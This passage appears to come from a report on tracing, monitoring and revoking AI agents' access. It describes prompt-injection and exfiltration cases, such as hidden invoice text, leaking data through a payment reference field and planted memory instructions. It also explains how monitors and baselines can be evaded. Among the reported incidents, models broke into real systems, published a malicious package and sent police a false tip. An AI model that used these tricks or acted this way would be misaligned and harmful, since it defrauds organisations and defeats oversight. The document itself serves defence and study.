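Authority should shrink at each step, as it did for the rate helper, but token exchange leaves this to the server's policy. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), points out that a service often cannot check from the token itself that a later agent received no more authority than an earlier one, so it has to trust whoever issued the token. If the policy is loose, authority can grow along the chain. In an example from the OpenID Foundation group, one agent has access to email and another has access to financial systems, and a third agent that can impersonate them has access to both systems.

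South describes two ways to limit the authority an agent passes on. The agent can request a narrower token from a central server at every step, which keeps control in one place but adds a delay each time. Or it can use token formats called Macaroons and Biscuits, which let it add restrictions to a token without contacting the issuer. Copy 7 could restrict its own token to exchange rates and hand the result to the helper. This is faster, but the central server receives no record of the helper, so its log will have no entry for that step.

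Even when a token lists the complete chain of actors, Jones and colleagues require services to base access decisions only on the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are included for information. If an unregistered agent passes a job to the invoice agent, the payment system can record the unregistered agent's name but must not refuse the payment because of it. The authorisation server would have to refuse earlier, when the invoice agent asked for the token.

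The chain may also be incomplete. The OpenID Foundation group describes a request that passes from a person through several agents to a service that receives only the last agent's name. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the standard, which allows nested actors but has no common rules for preserving, disclosing or checking the whole path. It proposes six sets of rules, some of which disclose only part of the path. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) adds that there is no consistent way to mark whether an actor is a person, an agent or some other program.

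Once a chain crosses into another organisation, the evidence is also in several places. In an example from Kühlewind and Birkholz, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Each company's log may be accurate, but the user has to combine all three to find out which agent made the mistake.

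In the proposed design, every participant keeps its own records and labels them with a shared trace number, which the agents pass along with each request. Each record also includes the number of the event that led to it, so an auditor can rebuild the sequence later. The IETF has not adopted this design. It declined Kühlewind's request for a session on agent traceability in July 2026, although Flanagan reports that one took place at its later meeting in San Francisco.

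### Authenticated delegation

An outside service may not know Alice or her agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, January 2025) proposes a way for such a service to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the person has given it the necessary permissions.

The proposal uses three tokens. An ordinary ID token, the kind people already use to log in, represents the user. An agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. The user then signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two and specifies what the agent may do and until when. It can also include an address where the service can log the agent's actions.

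Here Alice signs the delegation herself, whereas in a token exchange the authorisation server attests to it. Her signature is better evidence if she later denies having authorised the agent. But it shows only that somebody used her signing key, and an agent running on her laptop might be able to access that key.

Information about an agent's limitations can matter as much as its permissions. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials, so the portal treats it as a doctor and gives it a patient's full record, including a video assessment. The agent can process only text. It recommends a diagnosis without using the video, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it did not use all the information. If the agent's token had included the fact that it could not process video, the portal could have requested a human review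 of the recording.

Alice also needs a practical way to set the limits. South and colleagues would let her write them in plain language, have a model translate them into formal rules, and ask her to check the result. They argue that the rules should mainly restrict which files, tools and services an agent can use, because ordinary software can enforce such rules without interpreting anything. They leave the reliability of the translation to future work. Reliability matters for tracing because the log will record the formal rule. If the model mistranslates Alice's sentence and she approves the rule without reading it closely, the log will show that she granted authority she never meant to give.

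*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys later systems that tie authority to smaller pieces of work. AIP issues signed credentials for specific calls. In SUDP, the user approves a standardised description of an operation, and a separate custodian holds the credentials and carries out the matching operation. Records from such a system could show that Alice approved a particular payment, whereas the token above shows only that she allowed payments in general. But Alice would have to give approval far more often, which brings back the problem of consent fatigue.

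### What a log entry must hold

The OpenID Foundation group wants the link between agent and person to appear in every log entry the agent generates. An investigator needs several other fields too:

| Field | Entry for Tuesday's payment | What it lets staff establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 December 2026, 10:42:07 | The order of events |
| Trace number | Shared by every record of this job | Which other records belong to the job |
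| Preceding event | Alice's instruction at 09:10 | What set the action off |
| Actor | Invoice agent, copy 7 | Which agent acted |
| On behalf of | Alice | Whose authority it used |
| Action | Pay $4,800 to an approved supplier | What it tried to do |
| Authority | `payments.create`, until 10:47 | Whether it stayed within its limits |
| Outcome | Accepted | Whether the action took effect |

Kühlewind and Birkholz give a sample entry for an agent that adds an event to a calendar. It has most of these fields but not the outcome, which they expect the service to record. Without the outcome, a refused payment would look the same as a completed one. The Cloud Security Alliance, in *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), would also record the agent's environment and the policies that applied there.

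To check whether the agent stayed within its limits, an investigator needs a record of its limits as well as its actions, because limits change. If Alice's manager raises the agent's limit from $5,000 to $10,000 at noon on Tuesday, an investigator who looks up the current limit on Friday will wrongly conclude that a $7,000 payment at 10:42 that morning was within bounds. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore propose a separate record for each change in permissions. They also want records of what people and agents told each other, and of each delegation from one agent to another.

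If the invoice agent wrote the only record of a payment, a faulty agent could report a different amount from the one it sent. Kühlewind and Birkholz want the receiving service to record the request as it arrived. The agent can still keep its own log, and a mismatch between the two records would be a warning.

### Protecting logs from alteration

An agent with broad access might be able to edit or delete the evidence of its own mistakes, and an intruder who took over the agent might do the same. The simplest defence is to store logs in a separate system where the agent can add entries but cannot change them. The people who administer the agent should not administer the log system.

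The log service can also digitally sign each entry, so that any later change to the text invalidates the signature. But someone could still delete a whole entry, or keep two versions of the log and show a different one to each auditor.

A transparency log is meant to prevent this. It accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones, and it returns a signed receipt that fixes an entry's content and its place in the sequence. The company then cannot plausibly deny that the entry existed. Alice's company could store its full records privately and send only a hash of each one to a transparency log run by someone else. Kühlewind and Birkholz reserve this for consequential records, which seems sensible because the ten copies of the invoice agent make 432,000 calls a day, and most of them only look something up.

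A receipt proves that a record existed, but the record may be false. Attestation can add evidence that the approved software produced the record. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design still fails if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the parties collude.

### One agent, three people

Suppose the invoice agent takes requests from Alice, her manager and a warehouse clerk in a shared chat channel. Their permissions differ; for instance, the manager can see the prices in supplier contracts, but the clerk cannot. South notes that OAuth and OpenID Connect were built around individual users, and that no popular protocol supports an agent shared by a group.

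If each person asks for something different, the agent can get a separate token for each request. The log will then identify the right person if the agent uses the right token. But if the clerk asks why a delivery was so expensive, the agent might look up the contract with the manager's token and post the price in the channel. The log would show a valid request on the manager's authority. To discover the leak, an investigator would also need to know who asked the question and who could read the answer. South advises matching an agent's permissions to those of the people who will see its output, which in this channel means using the clerk's permissions.

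A joint decision is harder to record. The company may require the clerk to confirm a delivery, Alice to match the invoice and her manager to approve the payment. The token has one subject, and Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample entry has room for one person and one preceding event. If the log names only Alice, it leaves out the clerk and the manager, whose consent the payment also needed.

A more accurate approach would let the agent pay under its own authority only if all three approvals exist, and would link the payment to a record of each. The log would then list the agent as the actor and show what each person approved. This requires a log format in which one action can be linked to several earlier events.

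### A misled agent with valid permissions

In a different case, an approved supplier sends an invoice for $4,800 for goods nobody ordered. Hidden text in the file states that the purchase order has already been matched. Copy 7 acts on this text and pays the invoice. Every entry in the log is true, and none looks wrong. Alice had delegated the authority to pay, the token was valid, the supplier was on the approved list and the amount was below the limit.

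Zhou and Zhang's account of authority helps to explain what happened. A document can supply facts that influence an agent's decision without being a legitimate source of authorisation. Copy 7 could properly rely on the invoice for the amount due, but not as proof that the company had ordered the goods. It relied on the invoice for both, and a log of identities and permissions has no field for recording that error.

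The log is more useful if it also records what the agent read. Investigators could then see that copy 7 opened this invoice two seconds before it paid and never looked up the purchase order. If the log holds a hash of the file and the company has kept the original, investigators can find the hidden text and check whether other copies of the agent opened the same file. This is strong circumstantial evidence, but it does not prove that the text caused the payment. Staff could test this by running the agent again with and without the text, although a model's output can vary between runs.

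Traceability works here only in that staff can identify the agent, the person and the limits. It doesn't settle who should bear the loss. The limits also helped, because copy 7 could not have paid $50,000 or sent money to a supplier outside the list. South and colleagues point out that restrictions on resources still bind an agent that someone has tricked.

### The person behind the identifier

To trace a task across several services, investigators need something that links the records. The same link lets the services, or anyone who obtains their logs, build a profile of the person behind the agent. Flanagan describes someone who uses an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate, and a contractor who is looking for new work without telling current clients. Neither has to tell any one service everything, but a shared identifier could let others work it out by combining details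 such as an accessibility setting on one service and a job search on another.

Web tracking also links activity to a person, but an agent's records can reveal more. A browsing history shows which pages somebody visited. A record designed for tracing may also include what the person wanted, how much they could spend and which decisions they were willing to hand over. Investigators need this information because it shows what the person intended and authorised, which also makes it sensitive.

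Tracing data can reveal details of a company's work even after names are removed. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn about the tracing data sent with a request to an outside company. The trace number reveals that a job exists and roughly how large it is, the delegation chain reveals who took part, if only by pseudonym, and the references to preceding events reveal how the job was structured. A supplier that received such data from Alice's company might learn how many people must approve a payment. Even a hash in a transparency log reveals that an interaction took place at a certain time.

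A service can check an agent's authority without learning who delegated it. An outside bank may need to confirm that the agent can spend $5,000 of the company's money, but not necessarily that Alice delegated the task. Jones and colleagues allow tokens to represent a user by a pseudonym. South and colleagues suggest verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that let the holder disclose some facts and withhold others. A zero-knowledge proof goes further and can show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. South and colleagues think these methods are promising but say that fitting them into existing identity standards and regulations is still a significant challenge.

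Another reply is to make the identifiers harder to link. Alice's agent could use a different identifier with each service, so two suppliers comparing logs would not find a match. When a chain leaves the company, the company could replace the names in it with a meaningless code and keep the key. Agents could also encrypt the trace number so that only a chosen auditor can read it.

These measures protect people from the services their agents visit, but tracing an action still requires somebody who can reconnect the records. For a company's agent, that is usually the company, which loses little by hiding employees' names from suppliers. Its employees gain no privacy from the company itself. For a personal agent, the software vendor might hold the key that links the records, and could then see more of a user's life than any one service could. Services can also sometimes match records by time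 and amount, whatever identifiers the agent uses.

The case for these protections is therefore strong, but they do not fully answer the objection. A sensible compromise is for the organisation to give outside services proof of authority and a separate identifier for each relationship, and to require a documented reason, such as the flight dispute, before anyone inside the organisation reconnects the records.

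### How many organisations can trace their agents

The most detailed figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). The alliance, a non-profit, surveyed 285 IT and security professionals online in September and October 2025. Strata, which sells identity software, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, and the alliance analysed the responses.

Only 21% of respondents' organisations had a real-time register of their agents. Another 32% had records that were not updated in real time, 32% planned to build a register within a year, 8% had none and 9% of respondents were unsure. Many organisations kept their register in several places, with 60% using a separate database and 42% an identity provider.

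On tracing, 28% could reliably link an agent's actions to "a human or system" in all their environments. A further 46% could do so in some, 9% could not do it at all and 16% did not know. These figures do not quite measure the alliance's claim that many organisations cannot connect an agent's actions to a human sponsor, because an organisation that could trace a payment only to a scheduling program could count among the 28%. The share that can always find a responsible person may well be lower.

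About 45% said they had end-to-end session tracing, and 43% said they had audit logs that recorded the context of an action. These figures could be higher than the 28% because many organisations have the tools in only some of their systems. Agents most commonly logged in with fixed API keys, user names and passwords, or shared service accounts, and even a complete log of a shared account may not show which agent used it.

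A separate Cloud Security Alliance survey, published in March 2026, found that 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. Aembit, which sells identities for agents, commissioned it. Both sponsors benefit from alarming results, and the Strata survey's answers are more than a year old. Only 40% of its organisations had agents in production, so some respondents may have been describing trials or plans.

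## When an agent's behaviour counts as an anomaly

A complete record of an agent's actions is of little use until somebody notices a wrong one. The invoice agent at Alice's company makes 432,000 calls a day, so the SOC needs software to pick out the few that an analyst should check. Much of that software looks for anomalies, which are behaviour that departs from what the company expects of an agent, whether or not it does any harm.

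"Expects" here can refer to what the agent usually does, which software can learn from old logs, or to what its owner wants it to do, which somebody has to write down. If the invoice agent has read personnel files every night since its first day because an administrator set its permissions too wide, another night of reading them is usual but still not what the owner wants.

### Unusual, forbidden, hijacked or harmful

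An agent's anomalous behaviour, rule-breaking, control by an attacker and damage tend to occur together, but each can happen without the others. People often treat an anomaly as a sign of one of the other three.

When the invoice agent's payments triple at the end of the quarter, that is a clear anomaly, but every payment is correct and allowed.

Suppose the company introduces a rule that Alice must confirm any payment above $3,000, but nobody updates the agent. It keeps paying the right suppliers the right amounts, just as it did before. It now breaks the rule several times a day, even though it isn't doing anything unusual.

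An attacker might plant an instruction to send one supplier's payments to a new bank account from January in the agent's memory. Until then, the compromised agent behaves normally, follows its rules and causes the company no financial loss.

Finally, Alice types 400 boxes of envelopes into a purchase order when she means 40. The supplier delivers all 400 and sends an invoice for $4,800, which the agent pays. The company has wasted most of the money, although the agent did its job and no attacker was involved.

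Software that looks for unusual behaviour will flag a busy quarter-end, but it will detect broken rules, attackers and damage only if the agent's behaviour also changes.

### From log entries to an alert

Monitoring software first uses the log entries to work out how many calls each copy of the agent made in each hour, how much data it read and sent, and which systems and outside addresses it contacted and when. It might also count payments and refused requests.

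The software then builds a baseline, a description of normal behaviour, from a past period such as the previous four weeks. Suppose a copy of the invoice agent makes 40 payments an hour on average, with a standard deviation (the usual spread around the average) of 8. A careful baseline would have separate figures for weekdays, nights and the end of the quarter.

Next, the software scores how far each new hour departs from the baseline. A common score for a count is:

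score = (observed value − average) ÷ standard deviation

If copy 7 makes 72 payments between ten and eleven o'clock, its score is (72 − 40) ÷ 8 = 4. A destination has no average, so the software can score it by its rarity, for example with −log₂(*p*), where *p* is the share of past calls that went there. A system that receives one call in eight scores 3, and an address that receives one in a million scores about 20. An address the agent has never contacted would have an infinite score, so the software has to assign it a small initial share.

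The software raises an alert when a score passes a threshold. The choice of threshold trades false alarms against missed hijackings. If the hourly payment counts followed a bell curve, a copy would score above 3 by chance in about 0.13% of hours. Ten copies produce 240 hourly figures a day, so a threshold of 3 would cause a false alarm roughly every three days. With twenty independent measurements instead of one, it would cause six or seven a day, and probably more because office work comes in bursts. A threshold of 5 would nearly eliminate these false alarms, but a hijacked copy could then make 40 extra payments an hour without triggering an alert.

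The alert should tell the analyst what the agent did and how that differs from its usual behaviour. "Copy 7 made 72 payments in an hour, against a usual 40" is much more useful than "anomaly score 4.0", especially if the alert also lists the agent's purpose and owner.

If an agent behaves badly during the four weeks when the software builds its baseline, for example because an attacker already controls it, the software will classify that behaviour as normal. An attacker who arrives later can increase the agent's activity by a few per cent a week, and software that keeps updating its baseline may never raise an alert.

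### Rules, baselines and AI monitors

A SOC can also use fixed rules, such as the one-hour rule about changed bank details. A rule needs no history, so it works from an agent's first minute, and an analyst can see why it fired. But a rule only covers dangers that somebody thought of in advance, and the one about bank details will miss an agent that waits 61 minutes.

A statistical baseline can flag behaviour that nobody anticipated, such as a sudden stream of calls to the personnel system. However, it measures only quantities and frequencies, so it cannot show whether an action made sense. A $4,800 payment for envelopes would produce the same result whether the company needed 400 boxes or 40.

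In the newest method, another AI model checks the agent's record for anything the agent did wrong. That model can read the invoice, the purchase order and the agent's actions together, and might detect that the agent never checked the order. Some of these monitors review records afterwards and others work live. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a live monitor for models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gain internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

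AI monitors cost far more per record than rules, and they may classify the same record differently on different days. They also read the same material as the agent, so hidden text in an invoice that misleads the invoice agent may also mislead the monitor.

A sensible arrangement uses rules for dangers the company can name, baselines for sudden changes in volume or destination, and an AI monitor for records whose meaning matters, such as payments.

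### Why baselines fit agents poorly

Baselines work well for regular jobs such as nightly backups, but an agent's work is less regular. A developer may ask a coding agent to correct a spelling mistake on Monday and move an entire database on Tuesday. A baseline wide enough to include both tasks also includes an attacker copying the database, while a narrow one sends the SOC an alert whenever a developer asks for something new.

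Even on the same task, copy 7 may find a missing order number with two calls one day and need thirty the next.

A model update can set off alerts by changing an agent's normal behaviour. Suppose a new model checks each supplier's details twice, where the old one checked once. All ten copies of the agent would depart from their baselines on the same morning, and the SOC would get a burst of alerts even though the change was an improvement. Staff can discard the old baseline and collect a new one, but for the next few weeks they have little to compare the agent with. They could shorten this period by running the new model on last month's invoices before release, with payments switched off, and using those records as a provisional baseline. Customers can't do this if the developer updates the model on its own servers without telling them.

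New instances have no history. If each copy of the invoice agent restarts every hour, none runs long enough to build its own baseline, and the exchange-rate sub-agent exists for only two minutes. The usual solution is to share one baseline across a class of agents, here all copies of the invoice agent. A new copy can then be compared with the baseline from its first call, but sharing can hide real differences between copies. If copy 7 handles only foreign suppliers, it will look unusual every day compared with the other nine.

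Baselines should therefore work best for agents with narrow jobs, and the company can help by keeping jobs narrow. It can also monitor relationships that should hold however an agent carries out its task. For example, every payment should follow a successful look-up of a matching purchase order. That check still works after a change of model or a restart, and during a busy quarter-end. But it is a fixed rule, so somebody again has to think of it.

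### Ten bad sessions in a million

Even a very accurate monitor can raise mostly false alerts. Suppose a large organisation's agents run a million sessions a day, and ten of them are bad. The monitor detects 99% of bad sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of good ones.

The monitor will catch 9.9 of the ten bad sessions on an average day. It will also flag 0.1% of the other 999,990, which is about 1,000. The analysts receive roughly 1,010 alerts, of which about ten are right:

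9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

A perfect detection rate would hardly help, because it would add only a tenth of a true alert a day. A lower false-alarm rate makes a great difference:

| False-alarm rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alert by the monitor's accuracy alone and forgetting how rare bad sessions are. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this idea to intrusion-detection software and argues that, contrary to earlier belief, false alarms rather than missed attacks limit its performance. The later journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, adds that the false-alarm rate a useful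 detector needs may in some cases be unattainable.

The ratio doesn't depend on the size of the organisation. Alice's company pays about 10,000 invoices a day. With one session per invoice and the same rates as in the first row of the table, its analysts would see ten false alerts a day and a true one about every ten days. They could easily check that many, but after a hundred false alarms in a row, an analyst may well close the next alert without looking properly.

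The effect of a false-alarm rate depends on whether it is measured per call or per session. If a monitor judges each call separately and an invoice takes 45 calls, a rate of 0.1% per call would put a false alarm in about 4.4% of good sessions, assuming the errors are independent. That would be about 44,000 sessions in every million. A vendor's claim of "99.9% accuracy" is close to meaningless unless the vendor states what the monitor was judging.

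Ten bad sessions in a million is an assumption, though published figures suggest it is not absurd. hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises what Anthropic's monitors found in the records of one of its models, Mythos Preview. The model got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses), or fewer than 100 in a million, and transferred data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%, or fewer than two in a million. The comparison is rough because a session can contain many completions and the figures leave out whatever the monitors missed.

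### How analysts can cope with false alarms

Even at Sysdig's three and a half minutes per investigation, 1,010 alerts a day would take 59 hours, which is full-time work for more than seven analysts.

Alerts that are right only 1% of the time can still be worth checking. At Sysdig's speed, an analyst would check about a hundred alerts in six hours and find one bad session. That time is well spent if the session would have cost the company $50,000, but not if it involved a misfiled document. The SOC can accept more false alarms about agents that move money than about agents that answer questions about the holiday calendar.

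The calculation also counts each alert separately, even when many have the same cause. If a model update sets off 600 of the 1,000 false alarms, an analyst who recognises the cause in the first few can close the rest together. Erbacher's *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* revisits Axelsson's argument and recommends that researchers analyse false alarms as closely as real detections. For a SOC, that could mean finding the ten most common causes of false alarms each month and correcting the baseline for them.

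Another approach is to have a second monitor, an AI, review all 1,010 alerts. If it confirmed 99% of the true alerts and wrongly confirmed 10% of the false ones, analysts would receive about 110 alerts, of which 9% would be true. If its errors were instead independent of the first monitor's and just as rare, only one false alert would remain, alongside almost ten true ones. That is too optimistic, because a strange but harmless session is likely to confuse both monitors.

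The company can also wait for further signs before it acts. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that when attackers are rare, acting on every alarm is expensive, but a company that ignores its alarms gets no benefit from its detector. It proposes policies that set a waiting time before the response. Waiting is riskier with agents than with human users, because copy 7 makes another 40 payments every hour the SOC waits. The evidence the SOC needs before it stops an agent depends partly on how much damage a mistaken stop would do.

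### Testing monitors on real incidents

Anthropic has tested several monitors on records of its own models breaking into real systems. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises in which each had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the exercises online.

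Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the full records of what a model read, wrote and did, and found three of the incidents. An AI agent that did part of this search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and a fourth incident turned up among them in August. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs in total, and no others as serious.

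That is a rate of one serious run in about 69 million transcripts. A company's own agents could have a very different rate, because Anthropic deliberately included a lot of material in which such an incident was unlikely. The initial scan looked for internet access rather than harm, so the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged were not false alarms in the usual sense. People cannot do this work alone, because reviewing the flagged transcripts at three and a half minutes each would have taken one person about 67,000 eight-hour days.

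Anthropic then checked which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth:

| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| New live monitors that block actions | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Classifiers for cyberattacks, supplied with Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Classifiers for dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code | Would have blocked two |
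| Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Missed one and caught the others |

The last group missed the incident that worried Anthropic most. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. The monitor read this reasoning and concluded that no real harm was taking place.

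A SOC could make the same mistake if it treats an agent's explanation as evidence. Anthropic also showed the results of Mythos 5's actions to fresh copies of the model, one at a time and without the earlier reasoning. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. This suggests showing a monitor the actions and their results without the agent's account, at least at first.

The tests do not closely resemble the work of a SOC. Anthropic already knew which transcripts contained an attack, and it built some of the monitors after the incidents. Three incidents are too few to estimate a detection rate, and detecting all three doesn't show how much harmless work the same classifier would block. The models had been told to attack something, and each run involved 10 to 34 hours of activity, so the monitors had plenty to detect. Alice's agent, by contrast, can send a bad payment in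 a second. A company that buys its model from a developer may also lack access to the model's reasoning.

A more realistic test would run a monitor on a company's ordinary agents for several weeks, with a few staged attacks at times the analysts did not know. The testers would record how many attacks the analysts caught, how long it took to catch each one and how many false alerts the analysts handled on each shift.

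### A hijacked agent that uses only permitted tools

An attacker's control of an agent is especially hard to detect when the agent does only what it has permission to do. TNW's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes an attack that began with a request to summarise a web page. The coding agent tried its usual tool for fetching pages, switched to another download program, followed a redirect, unpacked an archive and wrote a decoder rather than use a ready-made program. TNW calls each step "defensible" and adds that "Nobody approved the chain." The agent was in a mode, the default since mid-August, in which it chooses and runs tools without asking.

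The attack exposes a weakness in judging actions one at a time, although that method would have helped with Mythos 5. Downloading an archive and writing a decoder are both ordinary work for a coding agent. A monitor needs to see the whole sequence to detect that either is unusual after a request for a summary. The two cases favour a monitor that reads the user's original request and all the actions in order, but not the agent's reasoning.

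Some attacks are shorter and leave even less to notice. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, explains how a chatbot with a memory and a web tool can leak personal information. An attacker plants instructions on a web page for the model to add private details to the end of a web address and visit it. The attacker owns the site at that address and reads the details in its log. To an outside monitor, this may look like an ordinary website visit, with perhaps fifty extra characters in the request. Anthropic had limited the tool to exact addresses that the user had typed or its search tool had returned, but a researcher, Ayush Paul, found a flaw in the design.

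The invoice agent could leak information in a similar way without any web tool. Suppose an approved supplier hides an instruction in a $900 invoice for Copy 7 to look up a rival supplier's prices and put them in the payment's reference field. The approved supplier would then see them on its bank statement. Copy 7 is allowed to read purchase orders and pay approved suppliers. The company owes the $900, and the payment goes to the right account.

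A baseline would almost certainly miss this, because Copy 7 makes only one extra look-up among the 1,800 calls it makes in an hour, contacts no new system and sends a few dozen extra characters. The rule about changed bank details would not fire either. An AI monitor might detect a rival's prices in the reference field if it received the text of that field as well as the amount and the supplier's name.

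A simple rule that the payment reference must contain only the invoice number would also work. The payment system could refuse any payment that breaks the rule, so nobody would need to investigate an alert. But somebody must first realise that a reference field can carry a message, as can any other field that an agent can write in freely and an outsider can read. A company could reasonably list those fields before it spends money on anomaly detection.

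Whether the leak was an anomaly depends on whether the company compares the agent's behaviour with its usual activity or with its purpose. The volume and destinations were almost the same as usual, but the agent's purpose is to pay invoices, so it had no reason to look up another supplier's prices.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, with no attacker involved. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was on the police site PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com. The model filled in the form there as though it were a possible witness, claiming to remember "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene. The site gave no description of a perpetrator,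 according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

The model's instructions told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. They did not forbid submitting forms, so on a plain reading the false tip broke no rule. Fortune mentions another case in which a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before that step. A rule could have caught that more easily.

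A baseline would have been little help in Philadelphia. An agent that visits random pages has no usual destinations, and filling in forms may be a normal part of its work. The tip was wrong because of its content. An AI monitor could have flagged it on the grounds that a program cannot have seen anybody in the street and that police forms should not be used for practice. A rule against submitting anything to police or emergency services would also have prevented the tip, without the need to judge its content.

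Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms among four kinds of unintended action and says that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. That seems a fair description of the result, since the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The monitoring is less reassuring, as Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) and Fortune, although Landymore gives the date as 8 October. The police called the two-month delay in detection and reporting "unacceptable".

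Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. Once they did, they took another nine or ten days to inform the police, which is hard to justify for a false statement in a murder case. The slow detection is easier to understand. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, explains that most of the reported cases came from a review of transcripts that started in July. The reviewers began with cybersecurity exercises and looked for the most serious incidents first. They searched later for milder cases in which a model had used real websites in unintended ways.

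It makes sense to look for break-ins before odd form submissions, but this order left an obvious falsehood unread for weeks, when one look at the transcript would probably have exposed it. Rijo also points out that Anthropic's report omits the numbers of incidents and transcripts reviewed, so outsiders cannot tell how rare such cases are or how many harmless records the reviewers had to read to find one.

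Anthropic says its new monitoring tools blocked every case in the report. As with the break-ins, the company already knew what the tools had to find. It has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that the tools catch such behaviour reliably.

A faster review of transcripts would have let Anthropic warn the police sooner, but only a check before submission could have stopped the tip. The safeguard that worked that day was the police site's spam marking, which kept the tip from investigators, so they had no reason to ask where it came from.

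## Revoking an agent's access

Once an analyst concludes that someone has hijacked copy 7 of the invoice agent, the company has to take away the copy's access to the payment system. Copy 7's token for Tuesday's payment is valid until 10:47. If the analyst cancels it before then, say at 10:43, she has revoked it. Otherwise it expires on its own, as every token does whether or not the agent has misbehaved.

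### Revoking, narrowing and stopping

A company can also remove only some of an agent's permissions. For an invoice agent that behaves oddly, the Coalition for Secure AI suggests steps short of full revocation, such as removing part of the authority a user has delegated to it, or switching off automatic payments so that a person has to approve each one. These steps are suitable when the evidence of a problem is weak, because if the odd behaviour turns out to be the end-of-quarter rush, some suppliers are paid a few hours late. But an agent that can no longer make payments can still read purchase orders, so restricting it this way does little against an attacker who wants information.

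Stopping the agent's process leaves its credentials valid, so a thief can still use a copied token. If the company only revokes the credentials, the process keeps running and may try any other credential it can find. A company that suspects a hijacking will usually want to do both.

### Why a cancelled token can still work

Some services keep a central list of open sessions and check every request against it. When an administrator deletes a session, the next request from that session fails. Many services rely on signed tokens instead. The payment system checks the token's signature with its copy of the authorisation server's public key, then reads the audience, scope and expiry time from the token. It doesn't have to contact the server, so the check is fast and works even when the server is down.

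Revoking a token does not change the token itself. The analyst's console confirms the revocation of copy 7's token at 10:43, but the token still has a valid signature and the same expiry time, so the payment system goes on accepting payments until 10:47. AARC's *Recommendations for Token Lifetimes*, written for research organisations, treats tokens that a service can check offline as impossible to revoke in practice.

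Narrowing an agent's access has the same problem. If an administrator removes the agent's permission to make payments, the change applies only from the next token, and the current one still contains the old scope.

One login can also produce many tokens. Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) warn in a NIST draft, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, that cutting off all of a user's access tokens can be extremely complicated and perhaps technically impossible when services check tokens on their own. In a post on a security vendor's blog, *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency*, Wes (2026) therefore advises companies to time the gap between the revocation command and the final denied access. The advice is sound even though it comes from a vendor, because a console confirmation shows only that somebody gave the command.

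### Short lifetimes, introspection and pushed notices

The simplest remedy is to issue tokens that expire sooner. AARC's default for tokens checked offline is one hour. The Coalition for Secure AI wants delegation tokens to last only seconds to minutes.

With five-minute tokens, each copy of the invoice agent needs twelve new tokens an hour instead of one. Ten copies make 120 requests an hour, which any server can handle, but 50,000 copies make about 170 a second. Short lifetimes also make a server failure more disruptive. A ten-minute failure would cut off every agent with five-minute tokens, but only about one in six with one-hour tokens if their expiry times are evenly spread.

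In the second remedy, called introspection, the service checks with the issuer that a token is still active before accepting it, so a revocation takes effect on the next call. But the invoice agent's 18,000 calls an hour would produce 18,000 extra requests, and each call would have to wait for a reply. The company also has to decide in advance what the payment system does when the issuer doesn't respond. Refusing every call would stop all payments during an outage, while accepting calls unchecked would let an attacker use a revoked token until the issuer recovered.

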